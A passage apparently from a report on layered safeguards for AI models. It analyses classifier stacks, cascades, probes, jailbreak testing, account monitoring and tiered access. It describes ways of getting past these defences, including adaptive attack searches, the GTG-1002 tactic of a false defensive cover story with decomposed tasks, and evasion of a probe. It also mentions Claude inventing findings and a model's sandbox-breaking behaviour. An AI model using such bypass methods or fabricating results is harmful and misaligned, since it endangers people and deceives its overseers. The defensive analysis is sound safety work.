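Now suppose that one attack in ten gets past all three layers for the same reason. These might be decomposed tasks, if no layer reads the whole conversation. Each layer still misses 20 attacks in 100, so it must miss ten of the other 90, or 11.1% of them. If those other misses are independent, all three layers miss 10 + 90 × 0.111³, or about 10.1 attacks in 100. That is nearly 13 times as many as if all misses were independent, although each layer scores the same as before when tested alone. A fourth layer that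 also misses those ten attacks could lower the total only to 10.

For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of attacks that both layers miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two layers each miss 20% of attacks, both miss the same attack 4% of the time when ρ is 0, 12% when ρ is 0.5 and 20% when ρ is 1, so at ρ = 1 the second layer adds nothing. In the example with a shared blind spot, ρ is about 0.44 for any two of the layers.

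The best layer to add is the one that catches the most attacks the current layers miss, which may not be the one with the best recall overall. Suppose the current layers miss 20 of 100 attacks. Candidate A misses only 10 of the 100, but 9 of those are among the 20. Candidate B misses 30, but only 4 of those are among the 20. Adding A leaves 9 attacks that get past every layer and adding B leaves 4, so B is the better addition even though it does much worse alone. An operator has to test each candidate on attacks that beat the current layers, because a score on a general benchmark doesn't show this overlap.

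For harmless requests, overlap between layers is an advantage. Three layers that each flag 1% of harmless requests independently will together flag 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If all three flagged the same requests, the total would stay at 1%. A new layer therefore adds only the false positives that no other layer already produces, but because attacks are rare, these can easily outnumber the extra attacks it catches.

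All of this assumes that each layer can block a request by itself. Many systems instead use a cascade, in which a fast check runs on every request and sends only the suspicious ones to a slower check, which decides whether to block them. A cascade blocks an attack only if both checks flag it. The table compares the two arrangements for two independent checks that each miss 20% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests.

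| | Either check can block | The slower check reads only what the cheap one flags |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | 4% | 36% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1.99% | 0.01% |

A cascade saves computation and spares harmless users, but an attack that the first, faster check misses never reaches the slower one. The usual remedy is to make the first check far more sensitive. It may then flag many harmless requests, which is acceptable because its flags don't lead directly to refusals.

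### Seven layers around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training. The strongest was an eight-billion-parameter guard model that classified both requests and answers. The others were a perplexity filter, a check for odd tokens, two activation probes, an added instruction that encouraged refusal, and a SmoothLLM-style vote over altered copies of the request. An automated search that took account of the defence attacked each layer separately and then the combined stack, using 100 harmful requests and repeating every search three times.

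| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 8% |
| Voting layer alone, the best apart from the guard | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| Six layers without the guard | 57% | 82% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 83% |

Adding six layers to the guard reduced successful attacks from nine to seven out of 300, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also more than tripled refusals of harmless requests. An operator facing this attack would have done better with the guard alone.

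The guard was much weaker against a different search, which violated the assumption that a disguised request still looks like attempted manipulation. That search tried about a thirtieth as many candidates as the original, yet 19% of its attacks got past the guard. The instruction encouraging refusal had made no difference against the original search, but only 7% of the new search's attacks succeeded against it, the lowest rate for any layer. An operator who tested layers against only one kind of attack could have discarded the layer that worked best against the other.

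Alotaibi and Ahmed could not tell from the correlations between failures which layers duplicated one another. Among the six weaker layers, the correlation between any two layers' failures was between 0.49 and 0.65, but two runs of the same attack against the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. When the researchers gave every layer identical attack prompts, two layers had a perfect correlation only because neither flagged anything. An operator measuring overlap needs an undefended run for comparison, since easy requests and inactive layers may otherwise be mistaken for a shared weakness.

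Testing the layers separately also made the stack look more secure than it was. The predicted attack success rate was 47%, based on the requests where all six weaker layers had failed individually, but the rate was 57% when the search attacked the six together. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but luck in the searches could explain much of it. If two runs against no safeguard each succeed on 74% of requests, and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only about 67%, seven points below either run alone. The gaps for the four pairs of layers they tested were similar, at seven to nine points. Either way, combining results from separate tests does not give a reliable estimate for the whole stack.

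Interaction between the layers better explains the extra refusals, since no search was involved. When the researchers ran the seven layers separately, at least one layer refused 60% of the harmless requests. The assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 out of 100 that no single layer had refused. Two of the layers change what the answering model reads, and together they apparently triggered refusals that neither caused alone. The stack also refused 398 of 400 requests from OR-Bench that were harmless but resembled harmful ones.

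The results come from single-turn attacks on two small, old models. On one of them, Llama 2, the full stack stopped all 300 attacks but refused all 500 harmless requests. Neither stack would be usable, so the experiment is better as a guide to testing layers than as evidence of how well a carefully tuned stack can perform.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic has published more about its layered safeguards than most developers. Its Constitutional Classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are named after a "constitution", a list of written rules that describe permitted and restricted content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, in which a language model generates example requests and answers from those rules. The developers then vary the examples by translating them, rewording them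 and adding known styles of jailbreak, and train the classifiers on the result. To cover a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate new training data.

The 2025 system had an input classifier, which read the request, and an output classifier, which read only the answer. After every token, the output classifier estimated how likely the finished text was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate rose too high. Users could therefore read an answer as the model wrote it, but the system could not take back text they had already seen.

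The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, strategies that each work on most questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues consider these the greatest concern because a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, told them how it was built and offered up to $15,000 for a successful strategy. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). No strategy they reported got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty for the first-generation system produced one universal jailbreak, though this may have been in a different round of testing.

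Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts while adding one layer at a time.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Share of remaining attacks stopped by the new layer |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 16% | – |
| Refusal training | 14% | about 1 in 8 |
| Input classifier added | 2% | about 6 in 7 |
| Output classifier added | 0.5% | 3 in 4 |

The last column is the right one for the selection rule because it counts only attacks that the earlier layers missed. Its values depend on the order of the layers, though. If the output classifier had come before the input classifier, its figure would have included every attack that both can catch. The testers also wrote these prompts to attack the complete prototype, so the 14% does not show how refusal training performs against people who face no other safeguard. Even the model with no safety training gave harmful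 answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because testers often changed the question to get past the classifiers.

An improved version used smaller classifiers and rules about chemical weapons only. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations. When the researchers applied the same method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. Refusals are therefore likely to rise as an operator extends such a system to more subjects.

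### The 2026 successor

Later testing exposed two assumptions in that design. The input classifier relied on the harmful request appearing in one recognisable piece, and the output classifier relied on the answer being intelligible without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that violated both. The attacks also reduced the model's capability, an effect called the jailbreak tax, but by different amounts. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

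The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. This took 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model read the answers. They then built a cascade to reduce the compute, and finally used an activation probe as its first stage. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

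| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last fall in cost came mostly from replacing the small classifier with a probe. In the two-stage cascade, the small classifier ran on all traffic at about a third of the larger classifier's cost, and the larger one ran on about 10% of traffic. If running the larger classifier on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. The probe costs almost nothing and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth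 of the cascade's cost. Anthropic puts the final system's extra cost at about 1% of the cost of running the model.

The probe reads every layer of the answering model and gives each token a score for harm. Training it was awkward, because each label described a whole exchange while the probe has to judge an answer in progress. A harmful answer may open harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to distrust that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not set off an alarm, and weighted the training error at position t by

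w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ),

where z_t is the averaged score, τ is a constant they set to 1, and the sum runs over every position s in the exchange. Positions with low scores then hardly count, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless. Confident false alarms count heavily. For exchanges that the probe escalates, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's.

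This combination is good evidence for choosing layers that use different inputs. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the small classifier's did. Pairing the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two text classifiers, and used less compute. All three were trained on the same examples, so the difference probably came from their inputs. They still share a constitution, and a danger missing from its rules could get past all of them.

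The probe is the cascade's weak point, since an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier. Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's internal states much harder to manipulate than its output. But in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the better probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests to Vicuna and none of the 300 prompts from a search designed to avoid it. That probe read one layer of a small model, and the search could check every candidate against it. Anthropic's probe reads all the layers, and Anthropic's testers used the ordinary interface. An operator who copies the design should give some testers the probe's scores and see whether they can keep the scores low.

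### How strong the evidence for the successor is

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four systems, and its discovery rate, 0.005 per thousand queries, is the lowest. But that rate is uncertain because it is based on a single discovery. If the queries were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rebuilt 2025 design's rate of 0.019.

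The tests also changed for the last two systems. The researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with marking guides and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the tests harder to withstand, which counts in the newer systems' favour. But the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage cascade either, and experts outside the programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. The same could happen with the final system.

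The savings are easier to trust than the gain in robustness. Anthropic says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, comparing the new system's 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points published in 2025. Compared with Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the older design, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Still, 0.05% is very low. In the earlier example, where one request in 10,000 is malicious, about 16% of flags would be correct at that rate, instead of under 1%.

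Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, examined several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and helped find vulnerabilities. In a separate report on its safeguards, Anthropic cites large-scale attacks on earlier versions and tests of release candidates by internal teams and external partners. Cunningham and colleagues thank both government bodies and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions but give no separate results for those tests, so the published figures for the final system are Anthropic's own.

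### Testing the product people use

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested whole safeguard pipelines, and their attack succeeded 71% of the time against one where an earlier attack had a 0% success rate. A pipeline needs its own adaptive test, even if its layers do well separately or against older attacks.

The test should also cover the software that connects the layers. In the 2025 bounty programme, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the deployment. The fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier itself had worked, so testing it alone would not have revealed the fault.

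Refusals should also look the same and take about the same time, whichever layer causes them. Otherwise an attacker can tell which layer blocked a request and work on bypassing one layer at a time.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate what a company's added layers contribute by comparing its developer interface, which usually has fewer safeguards, with its public app. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) did this for four consumer chatbots. One attacking model held multi-turn conversations in English and French about six kinds of harm, including self-harm and incitement to violence. A judge from a company outside the audit scored the replies.

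| Product | Developer interface | Public app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | Also resistant |
| Meta AI | None available | 5% |

The Gemini row suggests the app's extra layers did little against these attacks. ChatGPT's app seems much safer than its developer interface, but the app usually served a different model, so Steel and colleagues could not tell whether the added layers or the change of model made the difference. Meta AI used a classifier to block most attacks before the model answered. The audit can't show how much the classifier improved on the model's own refusals because there was no developer interface to compare.

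Claude's 2% is one success in 60 attempts through the developer interface, so a product can also resist these attacks without a full set of consumer safeguards. The researchers reached the developer interfaces through an intermediary, which may have affected the results. They also chose not to measure over-refusal, and they describe Meta's blocking as blunt. A 5% success rate may therefore have come with many refusals of harmless requests, or very few.

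Unlike these auditors, an operator can switch its own layers on and off while keeping the model fixed. It can run the same adaptive test on the full stack and on versions with one layer removed, letting the attackers adapt to each version, and send the same harmless traffic through all of them. If removing a layer doesn't change how often several kinds of attack succeed but reduces refusals of harmless requests, the operator should drop that layer or replace it with one that uses a different signal.

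The replacement should also differ in its training. If the intent-inference step reads requests and was trained on a public collection of jailbreaks, a useful replacement might read answers, start from a different base model and be trained on examples that subject experts labelled without seeing that collection. The two layers would then be less likely to share a mislabelled example or a missing category. Both would still miss a harmful task split between accounts.

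## Controls on accounts, access and repair after release

A company that runs a model can see patterns that don't show up in any single conversation, such as how fast requests arrive, whether several accounts share a payment card, and whether it has banned the same person before. Controls that use this evidence can work even when a safeguard wrongly infers the intent of a request. They also let the company respond after an attack has succeeded.

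### Monitoring accounts

Weak evidence about single requests can add up to strong evidence about an account. Suppose a detector flags only 20% of an attacker's requests and 1% of a harmless user's, and the operator reviews any account with at least five flags in 50 requests. If the flags are independent, the operator would review 98% of attackers and about one in 6,900 harmless users. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an attacker, about 40% of the reviewed accounts would be attackers' accounts. In the earlier example, where one request in 10,000 was malicious, a much better detector's flags were right less than 1% of the time.

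The advantage disappears if the attacker spreads the 50 requests over ten accounts. The detector would then have to flag all five requests on an account to trigger a review, and the chance that this happens on any of the ten accounts is about 0.3%. Flags can also accumulate on a harmless account, such as that of a toxicologist who asks about poisons, so a person should look at the account before the operator acts against it.

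OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such a process for threats of violence. Automated systems search for possible violations using tools such as classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists. Trained reviewers then examine the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation that calls for a ban. OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

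OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, whether or not the user has named a target, a method and a time. OpenAI gives no figures for flags, bans, referrals or successful appeals, so outsiders cannot tell how often it catches a real threat or punishes a harmless user.

Before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, detection worked but the later steps failed. OpenAI's automated system flagged the future attacker's account in June 2025, and the company banned it after human review but did not tell the police. Its vice-president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning. OpenAI has since made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible, and O’Leary wrote that it would refer the same account today. The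 attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders missed and the company found only after the attacker's name became public.

OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a different account of the decision. The lawsuits claim that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them. If these allegations are true, a better detector would not have changed the outcome, because the problem was who had the authority to decide. An operator should settle who has that authority before a case arises and record the reasons for each decision. Lowering the threshold for referral can also harm innocent users, for whom a visit from the police is far worse than a refused request.

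A business that builds a product on another company's model may look like a single account to that company, even if the product serves thousands of people. The business therefore needs its own record of which user sent which request, and a way to suspend one user without cutting off the rest.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computer systems. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it.

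The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Nothing in the text of their requests could disprove this, because real testers ask for the same work. The group's software also decomposed each operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, so Claude carried them out without seeing the larger purpose.

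Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, and that at its peak the group made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. That is faster than any human tester works, and this evidence did not depend on the group's cover story, although Anthropic does not say which signal led to the detection.

By then the group had targeted about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and the group had already taken data. Evidence suggested it had also handed its access to other teams. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. The bans could stop the group from using those accounts, but could not recover the data or remove intruders from victims' systems. The report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders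 cannot tell how long it went unnoticed.

Security specialists questioned the report soon after it appeared. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same intruders. He also said the attackers used standard techniques that existing tools can detect. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it.

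Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work is also disputed. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that the report does not show which tasks AI accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done equally well. Klein himself said that people had built the framework around Claude, which was the hardest part, and reviewed Claude's results between steps. They had good reason to review them, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them.

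These objections mostly concern how much Claude contributed and how useful the report is to defenders. They do not undermine the point that the attackers got past the model by giving a false purpose and dividing up the work, though the public evidence for that comes only from Anthropic. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a point that matters more for judging account monitoring. She found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model, and suggested that it wanted to be seen. If she is right, the case is weak evidence that monitoring catches attackers who try to stay quiet. Even if she is wrong, companies can report only the misuse they find, and heavy use is easier to find than a few careful requests.

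### Checking who is asking

Tiered access gives riskier capabilities only to users the operator has verified or approved. It can distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone who asks the same question for a harmful purpose, which is impossible to do from the question alone.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold its strongest models in two versions with different safeguards and access rules. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that both versions use the same underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards and is available to everyone. Mythos has some of those safeguards removed, and at first went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

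When Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Because users still get an answer, Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms than it could if Fable simply refused. At the June launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says that the new safeguards are just as robust, but Help Net Security reports no attack results to check this against.

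Access can also depend on the task. Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 defensively, without direct access to the model, through a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the customer fixes them. They do not have to join the cybersecurity verification programme to use it.

OpenAI set similar limits in September 2026 on GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" on its cyber risk scale. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

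An identity check requires someone to examine a user's claims about themselves instead of accepting whatever the user types. It also makes a ban harder to evade, because a new employer is much harder to get than a new email address. But mistakes in verification are serious, because a malicious applicant who passes then faces fewer safeguards. Suppose 1% of malicious users obtain verified access and face no safeguards at all, and 2% of the rest get past the public model's safeguards. The total success rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%. About a third of the successful users would then have got through verification, which might be done by a few people reading application forms. Operators should have testers try to defeat verification as seriously as they try to defeat the classifiers.

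The check also does not establish who is using the account today. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such cases are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. Insiders are even harder to detect, because their credentials are genuine and their jobs may explain their requests. Verified accounts therefore still need monitoring. Narrow permissions also help, since someone who steals an account approved for one kind of biology should not be able to use it for cyberattacks.

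Open-weight models limit tiered access more severely. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer cannot ask who they are, ban them or see what they do. Restricting a stronger model therefore helps only to the extent that it outperforms the best model attackers can run themselves. That lead can be hard to judge from a product's reputation. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 known vulnerabilities its models could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. If an open-weight model matched Opus's score, restricting Mythos would deny attackers little of the ability this test measures, though the restriction might still matter for harder work.

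### Keeping data to find patterns

Monitoring an account over time requires some record of its past requests, which many business customers' contracts forbid the provider to keep. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request.

Anthropic stopped offering that arrangement as standard for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Examples include a long espionage campaign and an attacker sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. Staff can read the material only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged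 it or the law requires the company to keep it.

In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. In a second version, OpenAI stores the content but only the customer holds the encryption keys.

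| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the content | Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys |
| What the company's staff can see | Flagged exchanges, through a logged process | The category and severity of an alert |
| Detection benefit | Automated systems can compare requests, and a person can read what they flag | Automated systems can compare requests |
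| Privacy cost | Sensitive material stays outside the customer's control for a month | Automated systems still process the content, and a customer may have to reveal it to win an appeal |
| Stage reached | In force since June 2026 | In tests with early customers in August 2026 |

The last privacy drawback matters because OpenAI can learn little from an alert's category and severity about whether the alert is right. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted at the time that OpenAI had published few details, including on how it would handle false positives. OpenAI planned to release a technical paper in September. Diario TI's *OpenAI busca detectar riesgos entre sesiones sin exponer el contenido empresarial* (2026) observed that until the paper came out, the system's guarantees would rest on the company's own description. The same article adds that OpenAI can also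 keep ordinary business logs for up to 30 days, so the two companies differ mainly in how they treat customers who want no data kept.

Leaving the investigation to the customer works well when a thief is using an honest customer's account, because the customer knows what its own staff were doing. But if the customer is the attacker, an alert would warn the attacker, and OpenAI would have to decide on a ban without reading the evidence.

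Anthropic has since moved in the same direction, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September. Customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's automated systems will alert the customer's staff. This was still in private beta in November.

Until the new system is ready, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible customers to use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but they cannot analyze a month of traffic without stored data. This leaves a gap because stolen business credentials were one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping data. Restricting which customers are eligible and how they can use Fable probably reduces the gap.

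Neither company reported in its announcement how many attacks its system has found that a request-by-request check had missed, so an operator cannot yet quantify the benefit it would get in exchange for reduced privacy. It can still choose a window that suits its own risks, but a 30-day window will miss a campaign that moves more slowly unless an early step is flagged.

### Repairing a safeguard after it fails

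Stored exchanges also help developers repair their safeguards, because developers cannot train a classifier on an attack they have never seen. Rewards for reporting weaknesses, which Anthropic used to test its Constitutional Classifiers, supply more examples and give people a reason to report a weakness privately instead of publishing it.

One reported example of an attack may be enough to start a repair. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues took a single example of each of several attack strategies, had a language model generate many similar ones, and trained an input classifier on the results. This cut the success rate of further attacks using those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of less familiar variants by a factor of more than 15. If 60% of attacks had succeeded before the repair, these factors would leave about 0.25% and 4%. The result for variants is the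 better guide to what follows a repair, since an attacker whose method stops working will probably try a variant of it.

Fable 5 is a more recent case. Its safeguards went through internal attacks and an external reward programme before release, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Within weeks, however, a jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls. The model was back by 1 July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". The earlier test result may still have been correct, because an attack can be serious without being universal. The 99% figure covers the technique that prompted the repair, not variants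 of it.

A repair can also block harmless requests that resemble the new examples. Before releasing one, the operator should test it and the old version on the same harmless traffic. The operator should also repeat the earlier attacks, because the new training may have weakened an old defence. Some repairs should be made outside the classifier. After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

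### Measuring detection and repair

Four measures show whether an operator is keeping up with attackers.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Time from the first successful misuse to the first correct alert | It leaves out misuse that nobody found |
| Time to fix | Time from that alert to a working repair in every product | The repair may stop only the reported example |
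| Recurrence | How often repaired attacks and their variants succeed again, and how many banned users return | A low figure may mean that nobody looked hard |
| Appeals | How many users appeal, how long decisions take and how many appeals succeed | Many wrongly flagged users never appeal |

The harm from one weakness depends on how long the operator takes to notice it and then to repair it. If attackers use it successfully 10 times a day, and the operator takes 12 days to notice it and 3 more to repair it, the attackers succeed 150 times. Halving the time to detect would prevent 60 of those successes, while halving the time to repair would prevent 15. Faster repair would matter more if publicity after the discovery brought in new attackers.

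An operator can measure detection times only for the incidents it finds, so data from real incidents make detection look better than it is. The operator should therefore have testers simulate misuse from ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the monitoring team, and count the attempts that nobody notices. These tests can run alongside an adaptive evaluation of the safeguard itself.

Appeal results need a similar correction before an operator can use them to estimate how many suspensions were wrongful. Suppose an operator suspends 1,000 accounts, 50 users appeal and 20 win. The success rate among appeals is 40%, but those 20 are only 2% of all suspensions, and the true share of wrongful suspensions could be 2% or higher. The operator would get a much better estimate by having a fresh reviewer examine a random sample of the suspensions that nobody appealed.

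### Allocating controls to three kinds of request

Suppose a general chatbot receives a million requests a week. The operator first sorts them by how much harm a full answer could do, whatever the user's purpose. Say 960,000 are low-risk, like the question about whittling a knife. Another 39,000 are dual-use, such as requests to find weaknesses in a piece of software. The remaining 1,000, such as detailed questions about making a virus more dangerous, could contribute to severe harm.

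| Control | Low-risk | Dual-use | Severe-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of intent inference | Refuse if the user states a harmful purpose | Choose between a full and a limited answer | Add grounds for refusal, but never grant access |
| Output classifier | None | On every answer to an unverified user | On every answer |
| Access | Everyone | Limited help for everyone, full help for verified users | Hazardous detail only for approved specialists |
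| Human review | After a suspicious pattern on the account | After a suspicious pattern on the account | Every exchange |
| Retention | 30 days, read only by automated systems unless the account raises a flag | 30 days | 30 days, longer during an investigation |
| Response to a new attack | Repair in the next scheduled update | Repair within a week | Withdraw the capability the same day, then repair |

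Intent inference affects decisions most in the dual-use column. With a 1% false-positive rate, about 390 harmless requests a week would get a limited answer, though those users could still rephrase the question or apply for verification. In the severe-harm column, one wrong guess about intent could be disastrous, so access depends on who the user is. The operator should therefore offer legitimate researchers a quick application process.

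Sorting first also makes human review more practical. In the earlier example, checking every flag on a million requests took about 505 hours. At the same three minutes each, reviewers can read all 1,000 severe-harm exchanges in 50 hours, which leaves time for the accounts that show a suspicious pattern.

The sorting is the weak point, because an attacker can divide a severe task into harmless-looking questions, most of which will be sorted into the low-risk column. This is why the table sets a 30-day retention period for low-risk requests, despite the loss of privacy. The account check should consider requests from all three columns together, and testers should try to get severe requests sorted into the wrong column. An operator that cannot justify keeping so much harmless conversation could shorten the period, but it would miss more of these attacks.

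The operator should also revise the categories as other models improve. When a new open-weight model gives the same help as a restricted answer would, subject experts should check whether the restriction still prevents any harm. If it doesn't, the operator can move that kind of request to a less restrictive category and assign the reviewers to other work.
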